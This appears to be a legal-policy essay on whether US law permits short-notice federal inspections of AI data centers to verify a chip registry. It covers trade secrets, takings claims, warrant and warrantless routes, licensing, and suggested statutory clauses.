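Even an inspector who reads only serial numbers learns information that the AI developer's competitors would pay for. The number and type of the developer's chips suggest how large a model it can train and how soon. The cabling and network switches show how it divides one training job among thousands of chips, which is difficult engineering that companies seldom publish in full. Empty racks suggest how many more chips it plans to buy, which a supplier could use when setting a price.

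The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are far more valuable. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Counting chips never requires access to the weights, and an inspection law could bar inspectors from connecting any device to a tenant's machines.

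The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) already makes it a crime for federal employees to leak confidential business information that they learned through their work, including during an inspection. It covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", which would include the layout of a computing cluster. Violators face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $100,000 or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

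The act allows any disclosure that another law authorizes, prosecutions are rare, and a company cannot sue under it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can instead ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. That helps if the agency announces the release in advance, but not if an inspector secretly leaks the information to a competitor. The act also does not clearly cover private auditors or foreign inspectors, so a law that relied on them would need its own secrecy rules and penalties.

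Public-records requests threaten trade secrets less at the federal level than they did in New York, where the city admitted that rivals might obtain the fees Airbnb collected on each listing. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least when the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. An agency that wants to protect chip counts should therefore make that promise in writing before it collects them.

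### The visit as a security risk

Data centers spend heavily on keeping strangers away from their machines, but an inspection law would require them to admit inspectors they don't know. A spy could pose as an inspector, and short notice makes this easier because guards have less time to check the visitor's identity. The agency could reduce the risk by giving each operator a telephone number in advance and requiring guards to call it to confirm every inspector's identity before opening the door. The call would take a few minutes, which is too little time for the operator to remove a rack before the inspection.

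Checking that the chips work creates a larger risk. Inspectors probe the machines under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald wrote for BIS, and a device they plug into a server could copy data or install malicious software. Most AI servers contain a small separate computer that can report which parts are installed without opening the customer's files. The tenant's technician could run that check while the inspector watched. A dishonest tenant could falsify the report, so the inspector should also choose a few servers for the technician to open and compare the labels inside with the report.

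Opening a server usually means switching it off. In the developer's cage, this could interrupt a training job running on thousands of chips, which the developer would have to restart from the last saved copy. In the bank's cage, it could take a payment system offline if the bank had no backup. An inspector could avoid most of this disruption by putting a numbered seal on the chosen server and returning when the job had finished. Under managed access, the tenants could cover their screens and network labels in the meantime.

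The agency's own files are also a target. A list of where every large group of AI chips is located would help thieves and, in a war, help an enemy choose what to bomb. Inspectors' photographs may show door locks, camera positions and cable routes. The intrusion at the OCC gives companies good reason to ask whether an agency could keep such files safe. An agency could leave the photographs at the site under seal and take away only the serial numbers and the results, but it would then have to trust the seal if a dispute arose later.

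### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A company could argue that a law forcing it to admit inspectors takes its right to keep people out, which is part of its property.

That argument became stronger with *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the rule took property from the growers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a government that gives people a right to enter private land must pay for it, even if they come only now and then, and that how often they come affects only the amount owed.

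Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent warned that this could threaten ordinary government inspections, from food plants to preschools, as Lewis & Clark Law School notes in its account of the case. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the growers, had told the Court that admitting inspectors is "frequently a reasonable condition" of a license. Roberts answered Breyer with three limits on the ruling:

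- An isolated trespass is not a taking. The owner can sue for the trespass instead.
- The government takes nothing when it uses a power of entry that owners have always had to accept. Roberts included searches "consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law".
- The government may require access in return for a benefit such as a permit, license or registration. The condition must have an "essential nexus" with the activity and be roughly proportional to its impact.

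Roberts thought reasonable health and safety inspections would easily meet the third limit's conditions. His examples included inspections of pesticides, drugs, hydroelectric projects and nuclear material. The union rule failed because it was unrelated to any benefit that California gave the growers.

The government could rely on the second limit today but not the third, because none of the three tenants in the shared hall needs a federal license to run its chips. Under the second limit, if inspectors have a valid warrant, or if the Constitution allows them in without one, the visit takes no property and the government owes nothing for it. The reference to state law matters mainly for state inspectors. In New York, for example, where the state constitution is stricter, a state inspector could lose this defense by entering without a warrant.

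If Congress did create a license, the conditions would limit what inspectors could ask for. Counting chips would be clearly connected to a license to run large AI clusters. A quarterly visit of a day or two would probably be proportional for the developer's 7,500 chips but might be excessive for the bank's 500. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court held that permit conditions are not exempt from this kind of review just because a legislature wrote them, so Congress could not avoid that review by putting the schedule in the statute.

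In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered when the government's use or disclosure of a company's trade secrets is a taking, which requires compensation. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to register them and give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data. Monsanto objected when the agency used its data to assess competitors' products and planned to publish some of it. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but whether there was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or revealing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law told companies how the agency would use their data, so a company that knew this and still chose to register had accepted those terms. Before 1972, the law made no specific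 promise of confidentiality, and the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act did not amount to one.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that bargain to ordinary trade. A Depression-era program made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are a healthy food, not a dangerous pesticide. He wrote that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until someone gives up a constitutional right.

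The developer would compare its computing to raisins, and the government would compare it to pesticides. Much would depend on how dangerous a court thought the activity was, which also matters under *Patel* in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though nobody doubted that cigarettes were dangerous. It did so partly because the state had offered the tobacco companies nothing of real value in return. An inspection law that kept chip counts secret would avoid the worst of this problem, because the owner would keep most of the secret's value.

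Equipment left behind after the visit is more likely to cost the government money. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law took a landlord's property by letting a cable company attach a thin cable and two small boxes to her roof. A camera bolted permanently above the developer's racks looks very similar. The payment might be tiny, since New York's usual fee to landlords for the cable was $1. Under *Horne*, the same protection covers movable property, so the owner of a chip that inspectors removed and cut open would have a good claim for its value, which could be tens of thousands of dollars. Congress could prevent most of the lawsuits by promising in the statute to pay that value.

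## Whether US data centers could lawfully face short-notice inspection

Suppose Congress passes an inspection law that covers tenants' cages and pays for any chips that inspectors take away. The law requires anyone who keeps more than 10,000 AI chips at one site to list them in a compute registry, and lets a federal agency enter the site to check the list. Inspectors count racks and read a sample of serial numbers, but do not examine customers' data. The statute would authorize these visits, but the Constitution might still limit the agency's power to inspect with little or no notice. The agency could treat data centers as closely regulated and inspect without warrants, or it could get an ex parte warrant before each visit. Congress could also make access a condition of a license to run that many chips.

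Few scholars have addressed this question. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models and hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. Lu comes closest on the Fourth Amendment, but writes about data the government might demand through cloud providers. Lu thinks the government can probably require providers to report objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used, but that demanding the customer's content is much riskier. That distinction favors inspections that only count chips. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines three kinds of legal challenge to AI licensing, but none concerns searches. A 2026 Congressional Research Service note on AI and the Fourth Amendment covers chatbot data and police tools. Cases about other businesses,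 including a dog kennel, are therefore the most useful authorities.

### Entry without a warrant

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas. State law allowed unannounced inspections and imposed a $200 fee if nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit listed four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its regulations are, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated.

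Companies have run data centers for decades without routine official searches of their server halls, and that history counts against the government. Even where a state had a record of inspections, the Tenth Circuit gave it no particular weight: Kansas had inspected kennels like Johnson's for 33 years. The government would argue that large AI clusters are new, and the Tenth Circuit accepts that a new industry can be closely regulated if it poses a substantial new threat, as nuclear power did. That argument works only if the government can prove the danger.

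Existing rules also do little to support short-notice inspection. Data centers must follow fire, electrical, air-pollution and workplace-safety rules, but so must many other large buildings, and the Supreme Court found general rules of this kind insufficient to make hotels a closely regulated industry. *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers*, an article by the law firm King & Spalding, describes AI chips as "highly regulated", but it is discussing export controls, which matter much less to a chip that stays in the United States. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that three states have passed frontier AI laws. According to the law firm Akerman, the California and New York laws require developers to publish safety plans, and the Illinois law adds yearly independent audits. None of these duties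 involves an official entering a data center. The Supreme Court could point to 38 similar state statutes when it upheld New York's junkyard inspections, but the Tenth Circuit found only nine states that allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of kennels like Johnson's, and thought that too few.

The new federal law's inspection clause could not supply the missing regulation, but the rest of the law would count, because the Tenth Circuit leaves out only the inspection clause when it decides whether an industry is closely regulated. When the kennel case returned to the trial court, the judge warned that the state's reasoning "could essentially turn any industry into a closely regulated one", according to AgWeb's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*. An operator that had spent several years registering its chips, meeting security standards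 and reporting incidents could hardly claim to be surprised by official attention. The argument that data centers are closely regulated would therefore be weak when the law took effect and grow stronger over time. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative law firm, objects to this feature of the *Burger* test, complaining that "regular searching over time can justify more searching".

Danger is the factor that most favors the government, but the danger comes mostly from the models, not the building. The building has high-voltage equipment, batteries and diesel tanks, but so does a large hospital. An operator could therefore compare its server hall to a hotel, which isn't a dangerous business just because a guest might plan something terrible there. The government could reasonably reply that the Court has allowed inspections of businesses where the harm happens elsewhere. A gun on a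 dealer's shelf hurts nobody, and the thefts behind the junkyard law didn't happen at junkyards, but officials could catch the problem as it passed through the business. A dangerous model first exists on a training cluster, and ARI points to evidence that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds while only their developers are using them. If Congress put detailed findings like these in the statute, many judges would defer to them.

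The reply is weaker for a data center that uses the same chips to render films or forecast the weather. Courts also resist defining an industry too broadly. The Fifth Circuit distinguished charter fishing from commercial fishing, and the Tenth Circuit distinguished Johnson's kennel from dog breeders. A company that rents out general-purpose computing would ask for the same treatment. Congress could limit the law to sites that train frontier models. But the argument from danger is strongest at sites the government already knows about, and the agency needs to count chips partly to find out which other sites could be training such models.

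According to the Tenth Circuit's survey, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. If the government failed to prove danger, an operator in Iowa, which is in the Eighth Circuit, could defeat the exception for that reason alone. At Abilene, which is in the Fifth, a court could still rule for the government on other grounds.

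Even if data centers were closely regulated, the government would have to show that warrantless inspections were necessary. It would argue that inspectors cannot wait for a judge because an operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds. But inspectors who get a warrant before they arrive do not have to wait. The Tenth Circuit was not persuaded by Kansas's argument that officials could seek a warrant only after the owner knew they were coming. It wanted evidence from practice that ex parte warrants would not work, or that owners refused entry too often for the agency to get all the warrants it needed. The Sixth Circuit rejected a broad power to inspect precious-metal dealers' records after a state official testified that only one dealer had refused in three years.

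A new agency would have no such evidence. To get it, the agency would have to inspect with warrants for a few years and record any problems the warrants caused. It is hard to see what those problems would be, since an inspector with a warrant reaches the server hall just as quickly as one without. The government would probably lose on this condition, regardless of how a court assessed the danger.

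A court might still treat data centers as closely regulated businesses, which are an exception to the usual warrant requirement. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* lists funeral homes and taxidermists among the trades that lower courts have put in this category, and a judge who agrees with those rulings may well include frontier AI clusters. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* argues that a trial judge in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took an "improperly broad" view of the exception. An agency would be unwise to base a national program on the hope that judges would interpret the exception broadly.

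### A warrant before the visit

Inspection by warrant requires a reasonable inspection program, a neutral way of choosing sites and a judge who acts in time. The program would be easy to defend if inspectors could establish what is in the building only by visiting it. The Court justified housing inspections on similar grounds. An operator could object that chips might soon report their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop that technology, and another four years to deploy it widely. On that estimate, visits will remain useful into the 2030s.

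Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hypothetical plan covers 200 registered sites. Inspectors visit the 20 largest twice a year and 18 of the other 180, drawn at random each year, for a total of 58 visits. A smaller site has a 10 percent chance of a visit in any year and about a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) of at least one visit in three years. At the chemical weapons inspectors' average of about 11 inspector-days per visit, the program would need about 640 inspector-days a year, which three people could cover, not counting travel and report-writing. The agency would need about one warrant a week.

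The number of registered chips is a neutral criterion for choosing the 20 largest sites, even though five or six companies might own them all and complain that the agency was singling them out. It is much like the number of workers, which the Supreme Court suggested as a criterion for workplace inspections, and inspectors cannot change it to reach a company they dislike. For the random draw, an office outside the inspection branch could pick the sites and file the list with a court under seal, so that the agency could not secretly draw again.

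The affidavit for one of the 18 smaller sites could be a few pages long. It would state:

- the section of the law that authorizes the visit, and the date on which the agency adopted its plan
- the registry entry, for example 14,400 chips in 200 racks, with the names of the operator and the tenants
- how the site came up, with a record of the draw attached
- which halls and cages the inspectors would enter, and during what hours
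- what they would do there, such as counting the racks and reading up to 300 serial numbers in each tenant's cage
- what they would not do, such as connecting devices to the machines or opening customers' files

A judge can check this against the plan quickly. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a drunk-driving case, Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges in Utah had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes. An inspection warrant with attachments would take longer to read, but half a day should be plenty. The judge's speed matters only if inspectors ask for entry before they apply for a warrant. The timetable below compares that approach with getting the warrant in advance.

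| Time | Asking first | Warrant first |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The agency prepares its affidavit | A judge signs the warrant under seal |
| Monday, 8:00 a.m. | Inspectors arrive and ask to enter | Inspectors arrive and show the warrant |
| 8:30 | The guard has confirmed who they are; the operator calls its lawyers | Inspectors enter |
| 9:00 | The operator refuses | Counting is under way |
| 9:30 | The agency adds the refusal to its affidavit and files it | Counting continues |
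| 1:30 p.m. | A judge signs the warrant | Counting continues |
| 2:00 | Inspectors enter | Counting continues |

Asking for consent first gives an uncooperative operator five and a half hours between the refusal call at 8:30 and entry. If a crew could disconnect and load a rack every half hour, it could remove 11 racks in that time. Those racks would hold 792 chips, or 5.5 percent of the chips registered at this site. Inspectors parked on a public road could watch the trucks leave but could not open them. Since most companies would probably consent, the agency might still ask first at sites with a good record and get warrants in advance for the rest. It would have to write that distinction into the plan, because otherwise an inspector could use the choice between the two to punish companies that complained.

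Getting a warrant in advance would let inspectors arrive unannounced, but staff could react once they were at the door. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out, staff could move chips during an inspection into areas that the inspectors will not check again. To prevent this, inspectors would need to choose the order of the rooms and seal each one as they finished it. They would have much less chance of catching a forbidden training run in progress, because staff could stop it while the guard was checking credentials. To detect such a run, inspectors would need logs that the operator could not alter, whether or not they needed a warrant to enter.

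A judge might also refuse the warrant. In Texas in 2025, a judge refused immigration officials an inspection warrant because he thought the search was really a criminal one. The chip agency would have a much stronger case if it sent no police, sought only to correct the registry and enforced ordinary errors with civil penalties. If a judge refused one of the 58 planned applications, the agency could correct the affidavit and reapply the following week without the site knowing.

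The random draw fits better with warrants than with the closely regulated exception. In the mine case, the Supreme Court warned that warrantless inspections may be objectionable if they are so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner has no real expectation of them. Under this plan, about 35 percent of the smaller sites would get no visit in ten years. Warrants solve this problem because a judge approves each visit. If inspections are done without warrants, Congress would be wise to guarantee every site a visit at least once a decade, which would add about ten visits a year in the long run.

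### A license for large sites

Congress could instead require a license to run more than 10,000 AI chips at one site, and require license holders to admit inspectors. Such a license would probably be lawful. Mark and Scher expect licensing of AI models to survive a constitutional challenge, although they think the First Amendment may protect some of the software. They think the amendment does not cover hardware, so a license for running chips should be easier to defend than one for releasing a model.

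The government would have more trouble arguing that license holders had consented to inspections. Under a Kansas law, applying for a kennel license "shall conclusively be deemed" consent to entry. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), which the Tenth Circuit had sent back. Judge Kathryn Vratil held the routine warrantless inspections unconstitutional and struck down the requirement that owners waive their rights in order to renew a license, according to Hawkins, in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts inspections*. The government could reply that an AI cluster is more dangerous than a kennel. That may be true, but it would only return the dispute to the argument about closely regulated industries.

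Loss of the license is much more useful as a penalty for defying a warrant. An operator could demand a warrant without penalty, but would risk its license if it turned away inspectors who had one. Since a shutdown would also hurt the site's customers, the agency could start with a milder sanction, such as barring the company from installing more chips until the inspectors had finished. Leading developers add chips so quickly that this ban would affect many of them within weeks.

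Licensing also gives inspectors a reason to see the building before it opens. Hawkins reports that initial inspections remain lawful in Kansas after the ruling, and the Supreme Court has long treated inspections before licensing as a separate matter. Such a visit does not need to be a surprise. Inspectors could map the halls so that later teams know the layout and, as Baker and colleagues suggest, check that the builders have not included hidden rooms for undeclared computers.

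A company could try to avoid the license by putting 7,500 chips in each of four neighboring buildings. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the law so that chips under common control are counted together if they share a network or a campus. It would also have to give existing owners time to apply.

### A tip, a university and an unlisted warehouse

Specific evidence of a violation can also support an administrative warrant, even for a site that the random plan did not select. ARI similarly proposes special examinations of developers after safety incidents or whistleblower reports. For example, an electrician might tell the agency that one hall at a registered site contains 2,000 chips missing from the registry. The affidavit should explain how the electrician knows this and, since the tip might come from a competitor, include some corroboration, such as a delivery record. The warrant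 should cover only that hall and should not be used to justify a full count.

The purpose of an inspection can affect which kind of warrant officials need. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a house fire, four justices wrote that officials can use an administrative warrant to find a fire's cause but need a criminal one if their main aim is to gather evidence of a crime. An agency that wants to correct the registry can therefore send inspectors. If it already believes the owner hid the chips on purpose and wants to prosecute, it should go to the Justice Department first.

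A private university with 12,000 chips, used for climate and biology research, would be an awkward target for warrantless entry because it could argue, as Johnson did, that it differs from the businesses the law is aimed at. The Tenth Circuit gave weight to dog owners already watching how trainers treat their dogs, and a university could similarly argue that its funders and review boards already oversee its work. With a warrant, this argument hardly matters, because the university is one of the 180 smaller sites in the draw. The inspectors would still have to stay away from the research itself. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research, and a list of computing jobs could show what a scholar was investigating.

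A warehouse missing from the registry is a harder case. Suppose one in Ohio draws 15 megawatts. By the two published estimates of power per chip, that is enough for roughly 8,600 to 11,500 H100s, so the building might fall below the 10,000-chip threshold even if it were full of AI chips. It might also be a bitcoin mine. Baker and colleagues suggest checking infrared images, as well as suppliers' records, since data centers need many specialized parts. The Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that aiming a thermal imager at a home is a search, but it relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so a warehouse would probably get less protection.

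Congress could make this case easier by requiring every building with a large computing load, say above 5 megawatts, to file a short declaration, even if only to state that it has no AI chips. The agency could then check a random sample of those declarations with ordinary administrative warrants. If the Ohio warehouse had filed nothing, records showing a large computing load would be specific evidence of a violation, and the agency would not need to prove what kind of chips were inside. A small or well-concealed site could still escape detection. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to work poorly against data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden by people who keep secrets well.

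### Classified halls and permanent cameras

A data center may have one hall that does classified work for the government and five that serve commercial customers. The main obstacle to inspecting the classified hall is secrecy, not the Fourth Amendment, since the government can agree to an inspection of its own work. The inspectors need security clearances, and the agency that uses the hall may not want another agency to have a list of its hardware. Cleared officials could count the chips in that hall and certify the total, while ordinary inspectors checked the other five halls and the power supply to all six. The exemption from ordinary inspection should cover only the certified number of chips. Otherwise, an operator could move a commercial training run into the classified hall.

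Cameras that stay on all year raise a different problem, because an ordinary inspection warrant authorizes a visit with a beginning and an end. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center's existing fences and cameras might be enough to monitor what goes in and out, if inspectors could share the monitoring. The cameras would point at the chips and doors, not at people's desks, but they would still record technicians every working day. Congress limits federal wiretap orders to 30 days at a time unless a judge renews them, and a judge asked to approve a year of video might want a similar limit.

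The government could rely on the First Circuit's 2025 decision upholding Maine's rule that puts GPS trackers on lobster boats. But both sides in that case agreed that lobster fishing was closely regulated, and data center operators would not concede that about their own industry. In a 2026 brief supporting the fisherman, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that *Burger* authorizes "warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance", and no Supreme Court decision settles whether that is right. Monitoring data can also be put to other uses. Landmark Legal Foundation noted that Maine's rule does not stop the state from sharing a boat's location with law enforcement. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the state's marine commissioner said that the data would "enhance offshore enforcement" (Whittle, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster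 fisherman*).

A safer law would let the operator keep its own cameras and require it to store the footage for, say, 90 days. If inspectors found a discrepancy, they could then use a warrant to watch the recordings of particular doors. They would lose live video, but the government would not have to install its own equipment or pay the operator for wall space.

### Clauses that would make the law safer

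Some clauses would help mainly with one route, and Congress could include all of them in the same statute.

| Clause | Route it helps | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, with evidence, on the dangers of frontier training | No warrant | Answer the comparison with hotels |
| Registration, security and reporting duties that start years before inspections | No warrant | Show close regulation without relying on the inspection clause |
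| A minimum and maximum number of visits, during working hours | No warrant | Give owners fair warning and limit harassment |
| Power to seek a sealed warrant before any request for entry | Warrant | Preserve surprise on the first visit |
| Written selection criteria and a separate office to make the draw | Warrant | Keep the choice of site away from the inspector |
| A separate ground for warrants based on specific evidence | Warrant | Cover tips and unlisted buildings |
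| Loss of the right to add chips for defying a warrant, but no penalty for asking to see one | License | Give the agency a usable sanction without punishing companies for using their rights |
| An inspection before opening, limited to the building and its chips | License | Find hidden rooms and keep the condition close to the license's purpose |

If Congress limits the number of visits, it should state plainly that the number is a maximum, because the Ninth Circuit treated a massage business's two yearly inspections as a minimum. Kansas's rules for kennels offer a better model for the schedule. Inspectors had to return within 3 to 12 months if a kennel had recently failed an inspection, but within 15 to 24 months if it had passed three in a row. The Tenth Circuit assumed that these rules were an adequate substitute for a warrant, although the state still had to satisfy the rest of the test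 for warrantless inspections. A court rejected a cannabis inspection program that gave officers too much discretion, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*.

Two more clauses would protect the chip count. Each warrant could order the operator to leave its chips in place until the inspectors had finished. An automatic freeze at every site without a warrant would be legally riskier, because *Patel* requires suspected tampering. Congress could also borrow an idea from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and make sites hold newly delivered chips for a minimum period before shipping them out again, so that an operator could not explain every missing chip by claiming it had been shipped out the day before.

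If Congress did authorize warrantless visits, it should also let the agency inspect with warrants in case a court struck down the warrantless visits. Kansas law allowed officials to apply for a warrant after a kennel refused entry, so inspectors could still enter lawfully with a warrant when Judge Vratil stopped the warrantless visits.
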